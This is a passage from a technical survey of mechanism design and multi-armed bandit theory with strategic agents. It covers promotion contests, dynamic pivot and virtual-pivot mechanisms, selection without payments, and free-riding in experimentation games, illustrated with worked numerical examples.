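Suppose she promises to promote agent a after 1.10 units of work, whatever happens. He is just willing to accept, because the discounted prize and the expected cost of effort are both 2/3. If she could nevertheless drop him after a breakdown, this contract would have an index of 0.736, higher than his strategic index of 0.727. But he accepts the contract only because a breakdown would not affect his promotion. If he has one after 0.5 units of work, his promised value is still 0.65.

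Durandard therefore allows the principal to abandon a worker only when his promised value is zero. Under the contract just described, worker a's promised value never reaches zero once he has started, so the index falls to his expected payoff of 0.5. Under the trial of 0.93, his promised value drops to zero when he fails, which is when the principal wants to drop him.

### From one worker to several

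With this restriction, the one-worker result implies that the strategic contract with the highest acceptable target is at least as good as any other contract at every outside option. Durandard then takes an arbitrary scheme and replaces the workers' contracts with strategic ones, one worker at a time. When he replaces worker a's contract, he treats the other workers as an outside option whose value falls in small steps as their indices reach new lows. The strategic contract for a is optimal at each of these values, so the replacement cannot lower the bound on the principal's payoff. After every replacement has been made, the bound equals the discounted sum of strategic index values given above, which the index contest attains.

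Durandard also gives a more intuitive explanation. Suppose the outside option in the running example is 0.564, equal to b's index. The principal gains nothing from trying b, so she gives a his longest trial and leaves if he fails. If the outside option falls at the moment a fails, she should give b his longest trial instead of leaving. She has no reason to regret how she treated a, because his best contract was the same at every outside option.

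### Why nobody departs from the contest

A scheme can offer each worker an acceptable contract and still be impossible to carry out, because there is only one promotion. For example, if the principal split the budget equally between a and b, both could be close to their targets at the same time.

The index contest avoids this conflict. The principal switches workers only when the current worker's type is at its lowest so far, and that worker's promised value is then zero. While a is on trial, b's promised value is zero, and if a fails, a's promised value is zero too. The principal therefore has to keep a promise to at most one worker at a time.

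A worker gains nothing by shirking. His type and index don't change while he makes no effort, so he faces the same work and the same target when he resumes. After 0.5 units of work without a breakdown, worker a's promised value is 0.79. If he then shirked for 0.1 units of time, that value would be only 0.79 × e^(−0.1) = 0.71 when he stopped working. Shirking postpones the cost of effort, but it also postpones the promotion, which is worth more to him.

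The principal faces a stronger temptation, because halfway through a's trial she would like to extend it from 0.93 to 1.52, and he would accept if he had no better prospect. In Durandard's equilibrium, however, a stops working if he reaches the original target and she does not promote him. The belief about him then stays at 0.86, so waiting would only delay the normalised payoff of 0.86 that she gets by promoting him. She therefore promotes him immediately. Because he expects this, he has no reason to work past the target before he is promoted.

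Durandard compares these strategies to a "grim trigger", in which a single breach ends cooperation. Each worker needs to know only his own type, the lowest type he has had, and whether the principal has promoted anyone.

When a trial ends without a promotion, no worker has a positive promised value. The principal then faces a new contest starting from the workers' current types, so she would choose the same continuation even if she could redesign the scheme at that point.

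The contest is not the only equilibrium. Suppose no worker makes an effort before the promotion and everyone expects the principal to promote a at once. In the running example, she can then do no better than to promote him, which earns her 0.500 instead of the 0.604 she earns from the contest. Without the power to commit, she relies on the workers to expect the better equilibrium.

### Breakthrough arms

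Durandard's main theorem assumes that a worker's type can always rise a little straight away. This rules out breakthrough arms, because until a breakthrough arrives, the belief about such an arm only falls. To cover them, he adds a little noise to the type so that it can rise at any moment, applies the theorem, and then lets the noise shrink to zero.

If the belief is too low for the hope of a success to motivate the worker, his target in the noisy version is just above his lowest type so far, and he reaches it whenever the noise pushes him up far enough. In the limit, this becomes the random promotion described earlier, which arrives at rate c/g − λp.

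Durandard adds that information is worthless to the principal in this range, and that the worker's strategic index equals the value of promoting him immediately. The running example contradicts this. At a belief of 0.2, successes arrive at rate 0.4 and random promotions at rate 0.1. After a success the principal has a good worker forever, and after a random promotion she has one worth 0.2 on average. For a very short trial, the ratio of expected reward to expected time is therefore

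(0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.41,

about twice the value of promoting him at once. With an outside option of 0.3, she should give him a try.

The theorem also assumes that the outside option is good enough to make trying each worker better than promoting him immediately. Durandard removes this assumption with another limiting argument, in which the principal never takes the outside option. The running example has no outside option, so it falls under this case.

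### Records that only the worker sees

So far everyone has observed every worker's type. Durandard shows that the contest still works if each worker observes only his own type, provided he can prove it to the principal. She needs to hear from him only when he reaches his target or a new low. He reports reaching the target because he earns the promotion by proving it. He gains nothing by hiding a new low, because his old target is no longer worth the effort.

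Suppose an agent has a breakdown that only he sees. If the principal promotes him only on proof of a clean record, he cannot win and has no reason to continue. If his word were enough, he would claim a clean record and take the promotion. The result therefore does not extend to cheap talk, meaning claims that agents can freely make and nobody can check.

### Dividing the prize

Durandard argues against dividing the prize because, under the conditions given earlier, the principal can do at least as well with a lottery for the whole prize as by giving several workers a share of the prize and a permanent share of the task. A worker who cares only about his expected gain is indifferent between half the prize and an even chance of all of it.

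The lottery helps the principal because she learns faster with the whole budget. Suppose, ignoring effort for now, that she commits half of it to one worker and uses the other half to try agent b as a breakdown arm, with an outside option of 1/2. A bad b then takes twice as long to fail as he would with the full budget, and trying him is worth only 0.25. Trying b with the full budget is worth 5/9, as found earlier, so a lottery that gives her an even chance of doing so is worth 0.28.

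Other contests do call for shared prizes. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues derive a contest that runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone has succeeded by the end of a cycle, the contest ends and all successful agents share the prize equally. Otherwise the contest starts again. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) study a designer who wants to maximise total effort. The best design resembles a raffle in which agents who succeed earlier receive more tickets. The designers of these contests use the prize to get people to work, while Durandard's principal also has to choose who will do the job from then on.

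### Wages and fines

If the principal can pay the workers but not charge them, Durandard can solve only special cases. The index contest remains optimal, for example, if a worker's wage depends only on his current type and effort, his type can jump down but not up, and the output the principal keeps never falls as his type rises. Paying the worker a fixed share of output meets the last condition.

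Suppose each worker in the running example receives a fifth of what he produces, both before and after promotion. Agent a then accepts a trial of 1.06 instead of 0.93. Expected total output rises from 0.604 to 0.607, but the principal receives only 0.485, so in this example she would rather motivate the workers with the promotion alone.

With unrestricted transfers, the principal can follow the ordinary Gittins rule only if motivating effort costs her nothing. She can motivate effort for free by threatening a large fine for shirking, which she never collects because nobody shirks. The threat works only if the agent cannot resign to avoid the fine. If he can, she has to pay him for his effort. In the running example, effort costs 1 per unit of time, as much as even a good agent produces, so if both amounts are in money, paying for effort would leave her no profit.

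### What independence contributes

The proof also requires the workers' types to be independent. A worker's promised value can then depend only on his own record, because his colleagues' results provide no information about his ability. Independence also lets Durandard treat the other workers as an outside option for worker a, since a fall in their indices doesn't change what is known about him.

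In the earlier example with two breakdown arms, exactly one arm is good, each with probability 1/2. With the same effort costs and prize as before, each worker has a strategic index of 0.727 based on his own record. If a fails during his trial, b is certain to be good and will never fail, so the highest running minimum stays at 0.727 forever. The upper-bound formula therefore gives 0.727, but the index contest earns 0.5 + 0.313 = 0.813. The principal also has no reason to put b on trial once a has failed, although the contract based on b's own record still requires it.

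Durandard says that very little is known about such cases in general, or about workers whose types change while they are idle. He thinks it is easier to relax the assumption that the principal's payoff depends only on the worker in charge, because Nash, as well as Eliaz and colleagues, found index rules for bandits in which idle arms also affect the payoff.

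## Agents with private information, with and without payments

Durandard's promotion contest no longer works if workers can hide their failures. A principal who can pay or charge her agents can solve this problem by making each agent pay for the losses that a false claim causes the others.

### Agents who set their own prices

Suppose first that everyone sees every signal. At each instant both agents name a price for their work, and the principal picks one agent, pays him his price and keeps what he produces. In 1996 Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki studied a buyer who learns about competing sellers in this way, and Leonardo Felli and Christopher Harris studied two firms competing for one worker. There is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which prices depend on the past only through current beliefs, where competition produces the same allocation as the Gittins rule.

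In the running example with breakdown arms, agent a can charge the difference between the two expected flow payoffs, p_a(t) − 1/3. His price rises from 0.167 at the start to 0.333 when the belief p_a(t) reaches 2/3, so the principal keeps 1/3 per unit of time while he works. Agent b initially asks for 0.111, which would leave the principal only 0.222. She is still indifferent between the two offers because, if she hires a and he fails, b will have no competitor left and will charge everything he is expected to produce, leaving her with nothing.

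Over the whole relationship, agent a earns 0.278, agent b earns 0.111 and the principal earns 0.222, which add up to the 0.611 that an index rule produces. Each agent earns his marginal contribution, which is the best total with him minus the best total without him. The best total is 1/3 without agent a and 1/2 without agent b. An agent cannot change what the others could achieve without him, so he gains from a change in the order of work only if it raises the total.

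Prices can be negative. As shown earlier, b should work first if his signal rate is 6 instead of 2, although a is expected to produce more. The equilibrium price for b is then 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.167, so he pays the principal to try him. He keeps paying until he has worked for 0.116 units of time without a breakdown, when his belief reaches 1/2. Sellers in Bergemann and Välimäki's 1996 model also charge less than their costs to get the buyer to try them. In *Dynamic Common Agency* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 1998), marginal contributions again lead to efficient equilibria when agents bid repeatedly and all have the same information.

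### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Now let each agent keep what he produces, and let only him see his own signals. The principal wants the total to be as large as possible but has to rely on what the agents tell her. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, propose the following scheme for problems in discrete time:

1. In every period, each agent reports his current state, which here is the belief about his quality.
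2. The principal applies the Gittins rule to these reports.
3. For the agent i who gets the budget, she calculates W₋ᵢ, the highest normalised payoff the other agents could produce without him.
4. Agent i pays W₋ᵢ per unit of time, and nobody else pays anything.

The price equals the loss that delay causes the other agents. While i works, their states stand still, so i's work harms them only by delaying everything they could produce. Each unit of delay reduces the present value of their output by r times that value, and this product is the normalised payoff W₋ᵢ.

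This price makes truthful reporting optimal. Suppose the other agents report truthfully and i will do so from the next period on. Whatever he reports now, his payoff is the resulting total minus W₋ᵢ. He cannot influence W₋ᵢ, and the principal maximises the total if she has the correct information, so truthful reporting is optimal for him. This holds even if he knows the other agents' current states. A later signal may still make him wish the principal had chosen differently.

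In the running example with breakdown arms, a pays 1/3 per unit of time until he fails. His expected discounted time in the job is 0.667, so he pays 0.222 out of an expected output of 0.500. If he hid a failure, he would go on paying 1/3 while producing nothing. After he reports it, b works without paying, since a could no longer produce anything. If b instead claimed a belief of 0.6 at the start and kept the job until he failed, he would pay 1/2 per unit of time for an expected discounted time of 5/9, and would end up with 0.056 instead of 0.111.

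| | Breakdown arms | Breakthrough arms |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.611 | 0.559 |
| Payoff of a | 0.278 | 0.226 |
| Payoff of b | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| Payments to the principal | 0.222 | 0.274 |

The principal collects more from breakthrough arms than from breakdown arms, although breakthrough arms produce less. With breakthrough arms, if agent a has no success during his grace period, the two agents become equally promising, and whoever works pays for the delay he causes the other. With breakdown arms, agent b starts work only after agent a has failed, and b then pays nothing.

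An agent's own signals do not affect his price. On breakdown arms, a's belief rises as he works without failing, but he still pays 1/3. With two agents, the price is what the other is currently expected to produce, as in a second-price auction. With more agents, the price is higher because the others could replace one another. If a third breakdown arm with a belief of 1/5 joins the example, a pays 1/3 + (4/9)(1/5) = 0.422, which is more than either rival would produce alone.

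In other problems the dynamic price can be far below the price in a single auction. Bergemann and Välimäki consider agents who each need a shared facility for one period. Suppose three agents' tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. In an auction for a single slot, the agent with the most valuable task would pay 6. With the dynamic price, he pays only for delaying the other two by one period, which comes to 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.96.

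Other payment schedules with the same expected present value, such as one with a deposit at the start, can give the same incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that theirs is the only efficient scheme in which agents always want to take part, honesty is optimal whatever the other agents' states, and an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. The proof assumes a wide range of possible preferences. The principal never has to add her own money, and she only has to commit to the current period's payment.

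### Virtual indices for a principal who wants revenue

A principal who cares about her own revenue will not always want the most efficient order of work. *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2013) studies a seller whose buyers know something at the outset and learn more later. The main example is an advertiser who knows its profit on each sale but has to learn how often its advertisements lead to one.

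Suppose now that agent i in the running example produces x_i per unit of time if he is good, instead of 1. He knows x_i from the start, while the principal knows only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As before, nobody knows whether he is good, and only he sees his breakdowns.

An agent with a high x can imitate one whose x is slightly lower. He would get the same work on the same terms but produce a little more, so the principal has to leave him at least this gain, called an information rent. Giving more work to agents with a certain x therefore has a cost, because it raises the rent of every agent with a higher x. If F is the distribution of x and f its density, there are (1 − F(x))/f(x) such agents for each one with exactly x. Subtracting this cost gives the virtual value

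x − (1 − F(x))/f(x),

which is 2x − 1 in the example. To maximise revenue, the principal uses virtual values in place of true ones and applies the Gittins rule. The virtual index of agent i is

(2x_i − 1) p_i(r + λ)/(r + λp_i),

or 0.75(2x_a − 1) for a and 0.60(2x_b − 1) for b. She never employs an agent whose virtual index is negative, even if the other has failed.

Suppose that x_a is 0.8 and x_b is 0.9. The ordinary indices are 0.60 and 0.54, so a should work first. The virtual indices are 0.45 and 0.48, so a principal who wants revenue starts with b. This lowers expected total output from 0.500 to 0.478. The order changes because a's virtual value is 75 per cent of his true value, compared with 89 per cent for b.

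Agents pay in two stages. Agent b first reports x_b and pays an entry fee, and the report fixes the weight his output has in all later decisions. After that, Kakade and colleagues use a weighted pivot mechanism. While he works, b pays 0.3/0.889 = 0.3375 per unit of time, where 0.3 is the virtual output that a would produce alone and 0.889 is b's weight. This comes to 0.1875 on average. He is due to pay 0.25 in total, so the entry fee is 0.0625 and he keeps 0.05 of his expected output of 0.30. The principal collects 0.361 from the two agents together, compared with 0.200 from the ordinary pivot mechanism at the same values.

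This scheme requires more commitment than the efficient one. Once the agents have reported their values, the principal knows that starting with a would produce more, and all three could gain by renegotiating. If the agents expected renegotiation, they would report differently.

With only one buyer, the seller can offer a menu in which a higher entry fee buys a lower price per unit. If a unit costs her 0.2, a buyer with x = 1 pays 0.2 per unit, while one with x = 0.8 pays a smaller fee and 0.267 per unit. The unit price stays constant over time, even if the seller knows that the buyer's value is growing.

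The principal pays no rent for what agents learn later. At the start, the agents know no more than she does about their future signals, so she can charge them in advance for the chance to use that information. Her revenue is therefore the same as if she could watch every breakdown herself. An earlier version of the paper, *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2010), concludes that a search engine gains nothing from monitoring sales on its advertisers' websites if it can commit to long-term contracts.

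The proof requires that what the agent knows at the start does not predict his later signals. Suppose, for example, that a buyer will learn his value tomorrow but has a private hint today. His value averages 0.6 after a good hint and 0.4 after a bad one. A seller who could observe the value tomorrow would charge that amount and earn 0.5 on average. A seller who cannot observe it, but always sells, earns at most 0.4, because a buyer with a good hint can pretend to have a bad one. She may earn more by selling less often, but then some of the surplus is lost. The theorem also excludes an agent who privately knows how likely he is to be good, because that knowledge predicts his later signals.

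Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2018) allow such links over time. The rent term in their formula also contains an impulse response, which measures how much a small change in the agent's initial type affects his current type. In the example above, x multiplies the agent's output forever, so the distortion is permanent. Suppose instead that his value in each period is half the previous one plus an independent shock. If his initial value is 0.8, again drawn from a uniform distribution, the principal subtracts 0.2 from his value in the first period, 0.1 in the second and 0.05 in the third, and the allocation becomes almost efficient over time. The impulse response can also be negative, in which case she sells more than the efficient amount.

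A formula for virtual surplus does not guarantee that agents will report truthfully, so Pavan and colleagues check this separately. They apply their method to repeated auctions in which a bidder learns his value by winning. A higher report may get the bidder less after some histories, but it gets him more on average, which is enough for truthful reporting. Fershtman and Pavan (2016), in *Re-matching, Experimentation, and Cross-subsidization*, consider a platform that matches two groups of agents who learn how much they value each other. In many cases the most profitable matching uses virtual indices for the links between agents, and the platform can implement it with a series of scoring auctions.

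### Selection without payments

Many organisations cannot make pay depend on results, and their managers cannot commit to a rule for assigning work. *On selecting the right agent* (de Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues, 2021) studies a principal in this position. Unlike in Durandard's contest, there is no promotion, and the agents' only reward is being selected again.

A new task arrives in every period. Each of two agents is qualified for it with probability θ, privately learns whether he is, and decides whether to apply. The principal can choose only among the applicants. A qualified agent makes a high profit with probability α and an unqualified one with a lower probability β. The agents want to be selected as often as possible, whether or not they are qualified. An index has no role because there is nothing to learn about an agent's lasting ability: θ is common knowledge and qualifications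 are drawn afresh each period. The only difficulty is getting unqualified agents not to apply.

The principal's first best is to select a qualified agent whenever there is one and otherwise an unqualified one, who is still better than nobody. This requires at least one agent to apply in every period. In the equilibrium that de Clippel and colleagues propose, one agent is the last resort and always applies, while the other, the discerning agent, applies only if he is qualified. The principal chooses the discerning agent if he applies and the last resort otherwise. The last resort is the agent who most recently made a low profit.

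An unqualified discerning agent can gain one selection by applying, but he will probably make a low profit and become the last resort. With discount factor δ, the difference between the normalised payoffs of the two roles is

V_D − V_L = (1 − δ)(2θ − 1) / [1 − δ + 2θδ(1 − α)].

He stays out if the immediate gain, 1 − δ, is no larger than the expected loss, δ(1 − β)(V_D − V_L). Substituting the difference gives the condition

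δ ≥ 1 / [β + 2θ(α − β)].

When α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the first best requires a discount factor of at least 0.76 if θ = 0.8 and at least 0.96 if θ = 0.6. If θ = 0.5, no discount factor is high enough. This is because the discerning agent works with probability θ and the last resort with probability 1 − θ, so being the last resort is no punishment when θ is 1/2 or less.

At a discount factor of 0.9 and θ = 0.8, the discerning agent can expect 62 per cent of the discounted work and the last resort 38 per cent. An unqualified application gains the discerning agent 0.10 but loses him 0.18 in expectation.

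de Clippel and colleagues prove that if this strategy fails, no other equilibrium achieves the first best either. The principal cannot exclude an agent as a punishment, because he may be the only one who is qualified. The harshest punishment compatible with the first best is to keep him as the last resort for as long as the other agent still has a reason to be honest. The strategy also works if the principal cares only about the current period, since she always picks the applicant who is more likely to be qualified.

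If the agents differ in ability, the patience required depends only on the sum of their abilities. It is the same for abilities of 0.8 and 0.4 as for two abilities of 0.6, and a fairly weak agent can keep a strong one honest. *On Selecting the Right Agent*, a working-paper version (Eliaz, Rozen and colleagues, 2019), also covers what the principal can get when the first best cannot be achieved. It assumes that after any history she can move everyone to the equilibrium she likes best. Under this assumption, if the agents do not randomise, she gets only what she would get from a single meeting. With θ = 0.8 and the other values above, her expected profit per period drops from 0.87 to 0.76.

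The same working paper shows that the first best can also fail when an unqualified agent makes a loss on average. The principal then wants only qualified agents to apply, but if the agents are equally able, no pure-strategy equilibrium achieves this. Because there is no last resort in this case, she has no lower position to which she could move an agent who fails.

With n equally able agents, the first best is impossible if θ is below

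1 − (1/n)^(1/(n−1)),

which is 0.42 for three agents and 0.23 for ten. The last resort works only if all the others are unqualified, and this has to happen less often than his equal share of 1/n for the position to be a punishment. Above this level the strategy works if agents are patient enough and profits reveal enough about qualifications. It is not known whether another strategy would succeed in more cases.

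### Learning algorithms for arms that keep or improve their rewards

In all the models so far, the principal starts with a prior belief about each agent. Computer scientists usually drop this assumption and judge an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which its total reward over T rounds falls short of a benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

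An algorithm with low regret in theory can still earn little revenue if the arms are people who keep part of what they produce. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, by Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, studies arms that see their true reward, can hand over any part of it and keep the rest. It cites a result by Mark Braverman and colleagues that arms facing a standard algorithm can tacitly agree to hand over very little, so that the principal's average revenue goes to zero.

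Even a well-designed algorithm cannot guarantee the principal the best arm's mean reward. If two arms produce 0.7 and 0.5 on average, the better one needs to hand over only slightly more than 0.5 to be more attractive. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore measure regret against the second-highest mean. The best arm keeps its advantage over the second-best arm, as in the pivot mechanism with two agents.

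The algorithm first uses all the arms in turn and drops an arm once its reported rewards are clearly lower than the leader's. The last remaining arm must keep reporting about as much as the runner-up did, or the principal stops using it and cancels its bonus. This bonus, paid at the end, is the amount by which the arm's reports exceeded the runner-up's average. The principal also pays bonuses to the arms she dropped, with larger bonuses for those that came closer to the leader.

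An arm that keeps more of its reward is therefore dropped sooner and gets a smaller bonus. Each arm does best by handing over everything, whatever the others do. If the mean rewards are clearly different, regret grows only as log T. For a fixed number of arms, it grows as √(T log T) in the worst case. The earlier algorithm by Braverman and colleagues has a bound of order T^(2/3) when arms cannot report more than they receive. That algorithm tries the arms for a fixed length of time. An arm cannot lose rounds by cheating during the trial, so the bonus for honesty has to grow with the trial's length.

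The principal can do better if the arms also value being chosen. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies arms that earn 1 each time the principal uses them, minus the cost of any effort. After seeing its reward, an arm can either keep some of it or work to raise it to a personal maximum. Suppose an arm's rewards average 0.5 and its maximum is 0.9. Each time it is used, it earns an average of 1.5 if it keeps everything and 0.6 if it always delivers its maximum, but the principal would soon stop using an arm that kept everything.

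If at least two arms can reach the highest maximum and everyone knows that maximum, the principal's average revenue approaches it in equilibrium. Esmaeili and colleagues show that some standard algorithms achieve this, including one that usually picks the arm with the best record and occasionally picks a random one. If the maximum is not known, they add a second-price auction. The arms cannot see which arm the principal chooses in other rounds, which prevents the collusion that Braverman and colleagues found.

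They also consider the case where some arms do not play an equilibrium. If at least one arm is honest, meaning that it never lowers its rewards, average revenue is asymptotically no lower than the mean reward of the best honest arm. The index results above offer no comparable guarantee, since they assume that every agent responds optimally to his incentives.

A regret guarantee holds without a prior, but it ignores discounting and gives little information about how much the principal loses early on. An index rule maximises the discounted payoff for a given prior, but it can abandon good arms. In the earlier example, where agent a is the only agent and the outside option is 1/2, the rule drops a good breakthrough arm with probability 1/3. Since agent a is good with probability 1/2 and would then produce 1/2 more than the outside option, the principal eventually loses 1/12 per unit of time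 on average. Her regret therefore grows in proportion to T, even though her policy is optimal at her discount rate.

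## Agents who decide for themselves how much to experiment

We now drop the principal and return to the model of Keller and colleagues, in which each of N agents divides his own unit of budget between a safe arm and a common risky arm, and all agents see all choices and results. The safe arm pays a flow of s. The risky arm is a breakthrough arm that pays g per unit of time if it is good. The example below uses r = 1, λ = 2, g = 1 and s = 0.5.

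A lone agent could rely on the Gittins index of the risky arm and, as before, would stop experimenting at a belief of 1/4. At a belief of 1/3, where the index is 0.60, he would still experiment. But in the symmetric equilibrium with two agents, described below, each spends less than a tenth of his time on the risky arm at that belief. The index measures the value of an experiment to someone who can learn only from his own experiments, and these agents can also learn from each other.

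### What the agents would do together

Suppose first that the agents cooperate to maximise their average payoff. A unit of work on the risky arm costs the agent who does it s − gp in lost income, where p is the common belief. It produces a success at rate λp, after which all N agents use the risky arm for good and each gains g − s per unit of time. At the belief where they should stop, the cost equals the total benefit:

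s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r.

Solving for p gives the cooperative cut-off,

p*_N = rs / [rg + Nλ(g − s)].

All agents should work full-time on the risky arm above this belief and not at all below it. In the example, the cut-off is 0.25 for one agent, 0.167 for two and 0.045 for ten. Starting from a belief of 1/2, one agent would give up on a good arm with probability 1/3, two cooperating agents with probability 1/5, and ten with probability 1/21.

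Each agent's payoff under cooperation is

gp + (s − gp*_N) × (1 − p)/(1 − p*_N) × (o*/o)^(r/(Nλ)),

where o and o* are the odds at the current belief and at the cut-off. The first term is the payoff from using the risky arm for ever. The rest is the value of being able to stop: the gain from switching to the safe arm at the cut-off, times the probability of getting there without a success, times the discount factor for the time it takes. At a belief of 1/2 this gives 0.634 for each of two agents, compared with 0.596 for an agent on his own.

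### Free-riding

A self-interested agent counts only his own share of the benefit. Near the cooperative cut-off, that share is 1/N of the payoff he gives up by experimenting, so he would rather use the safe arm and let the others experiment. Keller and colleagues prove that, as a result, every Markov perfect equilibrium (one in which behaviour depends only on the current belief) is inefficient.

Let b be the value to one agent of a unit of work on the risky arm, no matter who does it, and let K be the total amount of such work the others are doing. If the agent himself contributes a share k, his payoff is

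u = s + Kb + k[b − (s − gp)].

He contributes everything if b is greater than the cost s − gp and nothing if it is smaller. Replacing b by the cost shows that he experiments only if

u ≥ s + K(s − gp).

The right-hand side rises with K whenever experimenting is costly, so the more the others experiment, the better an agent's prospects must be before he experiments too.

In the symmetric equilibrium there is a range of beliefs where every agent is indifferent and divides his time. The others' work is then K = (N − 1)k, so

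k = (u − s) / [(N − 1)(s − gp)].

The payoff u comes from the condition that b equals the cost. In the example it is

u(p) = 1/2 + (1/4){4p − 1 − (1 − p) ln[3p/(1 − p)]}.

With two agents, both work full-time on the risky arm at beliefs above 0.434. Below that, each gives it 46 per cent of his time at a belief of 0.40, 9.5 per cent at 1/3 and 3 per cent at 0.30. Both stop experimenting at 0.25, where a lone agent would also stop, because neither expects the other to experiment further and so another experiment has only the value it would have to a lone agent. Near 0.25, the share of time each agent gives the risky arm shrinks with the square of the belief's distance from 0.25, so the belief keeps approaching the cut-off but never reaches it.

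More agents do not help in this range. The formula for u does not contain N, so an agent's payoff at a belief of 1/3 is 0.516 whether he has one partner or nine. At this belief, a lone agent would do a full unit of work on the risky arm, while two agents together do 0.19 units and ten together do only 0.11. If the arm is good and the agents start from a belief of 1/2, they drop it with probability 1/3, however many of them there are.

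### Why someone must switch roles

In equilibrium, the agents cannot all follow a rule of using the risky arm only above some cut-off. If two agents had the same cut-off, then just above it each would have a payoff barely higher than s while the other was experimenting, so each would prefer to stop and watch.

Suppose instead that agent 1 has the lower cut-off. Between the two cut-offs he experiments alone while agent 2 watches, so agent 2 has the higher payoff. At his own cut-off, agent 2 must be indifferent between joining in and watching. Agent 1 has a lower payoff there, so he would rather not experiment alongside agent 2, although his strategy requires it.

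The agents therefore have to switch roles at some belief. In the most unequal equilibrium of this kind, both agents experiment at beliefs above 0.436, only agent 2 experiments between 0.436 and 0.409, and only agent 1 experiments between 0.409 and 0.25. If they switch roles more often below 0.409, their payoffs move closer together. An agent with a low payoff joins in only at a higher belief, so bringing the payoffs together also widens the range of beliefs at which both experiment.

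| Two agents | Payoff at a belief of 1/2 | Payoff at a belief of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each entirely on his own | 0.596 | 0.515 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.609 | 0.516 |
| Most unequal turn-taking, agent 1 | 0.606 | 0.515 |
| Most unequal turn-taking, agent 2 | 0.636 | 0.551 |
| Very frequent turn-taking, each | 0.622 | 0.533 |
| Cooperation | 0.634 | 0.545 |

At a belief of 1/2, the symmetric equilibrium achieves about a third of the possible gain from having a partner, and frequent turn-taking achieves about two thirds. At a belief of 1/3, the symmetric equilibrium achieves almost none of this gain. In the most unequal equilibrium, agent 2 does better than he would under cooperation because he learns so much while agent 1 bears the burden of experimenting.

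If the agents exchange roles only finitely many times, experimentation still stops at a belief of 0.25, because nobody takes over from the last agent to experiment. Keller and colleagues avoid this by letting the agents exchange roles infinitely often within a finite time, in ever shorter turns. No agent then has a last turn, and each experiments because the other's next turn starts only once the belief has fallen far enough. The agents can keep experimenting until the belief is as close as they like to the cooperative cut-off of 0.167, but they get there too slowly because only one of them experiments at a time.

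### Inconclusive successes and encouragement

Bolton and Harris, whose model has continuously fluctuating payoffs, found an encouragement effect that works against free-riding. An agent may experiment at beliefs where he would have given up on his own, because good news would bring the others back to the risky arm and he would learn from their results. The effect is missing when successes are conclusive, because after a success brings the others back, the agent has nothing left to learn from their results.

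The effect returns in Keller and Rady's model of inconclusive successes. With the earlier success rates of 2 for a good arm and 1 for a bad one, and expected payoffs of 1 and 0, a lone agent now stops at a belief of 0.386, and two cooperating agents would stop at 1/3. A success at 0.386 raises the belief to 0.557, where both agents want to use the risky arm but are still unsure whether it is good. The partner's later results are therefore useful to the agent who had the success.

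Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one agent experiments below the lone agent's cut-off belief. If everyone stopped at that belief, a success there would have to be worth no more to an agent with partners than to a lone agent. But it is worth more, because his partners would also experiment after the success and he would get their information for free.

The effect can be small. With these rates, two agents in the symmetric equilibrium stop experimenting at a belief of 0.379, much closer to the lone agent's 0.386 than to the cooperative 0.333. At a belief of 1/2, each agent's payoff is 0.552, compared with 0.542 alone and 0.563 under cooperation.

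Here too, agents do better by taking turns than in the symmetric equilibrium, and Keller and Rady explain why by looking at what happens when an agent shirks. In the symmetric equilibrium, shirking makes the common belief fall more slowly. The others experiment more at higher beliefs, so they make up for part of the missing work and the shirker gains. When agents take turns, shirking freezes the belief, and the other agent's turn does not come until the belief moves, so the shirker only prolongs his own turn.

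When successes are conclusive, the agent who experiments last is worse off just above the final cut-off than in the symmetric equilibrium. In the table, agent 1 gets slightly less than the symmetric payoff of 0.516 at a belief of 1/3. Encouragement removes this problem. When successes are inconclusive and agents swap roles often enough, every agent is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium at all beliefs short of certainty where anyone experiments.

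In a series of numerical examples with two agents, Keller and Rady rewarded the last experimenter with a higher payoff after a success. That agent was willing to continue at lower beliefs, which raised the average payoff at those beliefs. But the other agent, whose payoff fell, stopped experimenting earlier at high beliefs, which lowered the average payoff there. Keller and Rady conjecture that no Markov perfect equilibrium is best at every belief.

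### Strategies that remember the past

The inefficiency also depends on restricting agents to Markov strategies. If agents can condition on the whole history, they can respond to shirking by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. In *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2022) prove that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs have a diffusion component (a continuous random fluctuation, as in Bolton and Harris's model). Equilibria in which all agents behave alike after every history are enough to achieve efficiency. The result also holds as a limit of discrete-time games, so it is not an artifact of continuous time.

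The promise of future experimentation by others is a stronger incentive when beliefs fluctuate continuously. Over a short interval dt, an experiment costs an amount proportional to dt, but the belief moves up or down by an amount proportional to √dt, which is much larger. Suppose the others will experiment whenever the belief rises above some level, but will stop if an agent shirks. Even close to that level, the agent then has much more to lose by shirking than the cost he would save. With conclusive breakthroughs, good news arrives only with a probability proportional to dt. After it arrives, everyone uses the risky arm whatever happened before, so the others have no reward to withhold from an agent who shirked.

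In the breakthrough model, the best equilibrium is therefore only a partial remedy. Hörner and colleagues show that all agents experiment full-time until their belief falls to the lone agent's cut-off and then stop, so they learn at the efficient speed but still give up too soon. With two agents in the example, each gets a payoff of 0.627 at a belief of 1/2, which captures about four fifths of the possible gain from having a partner.

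### Results that others cannot see

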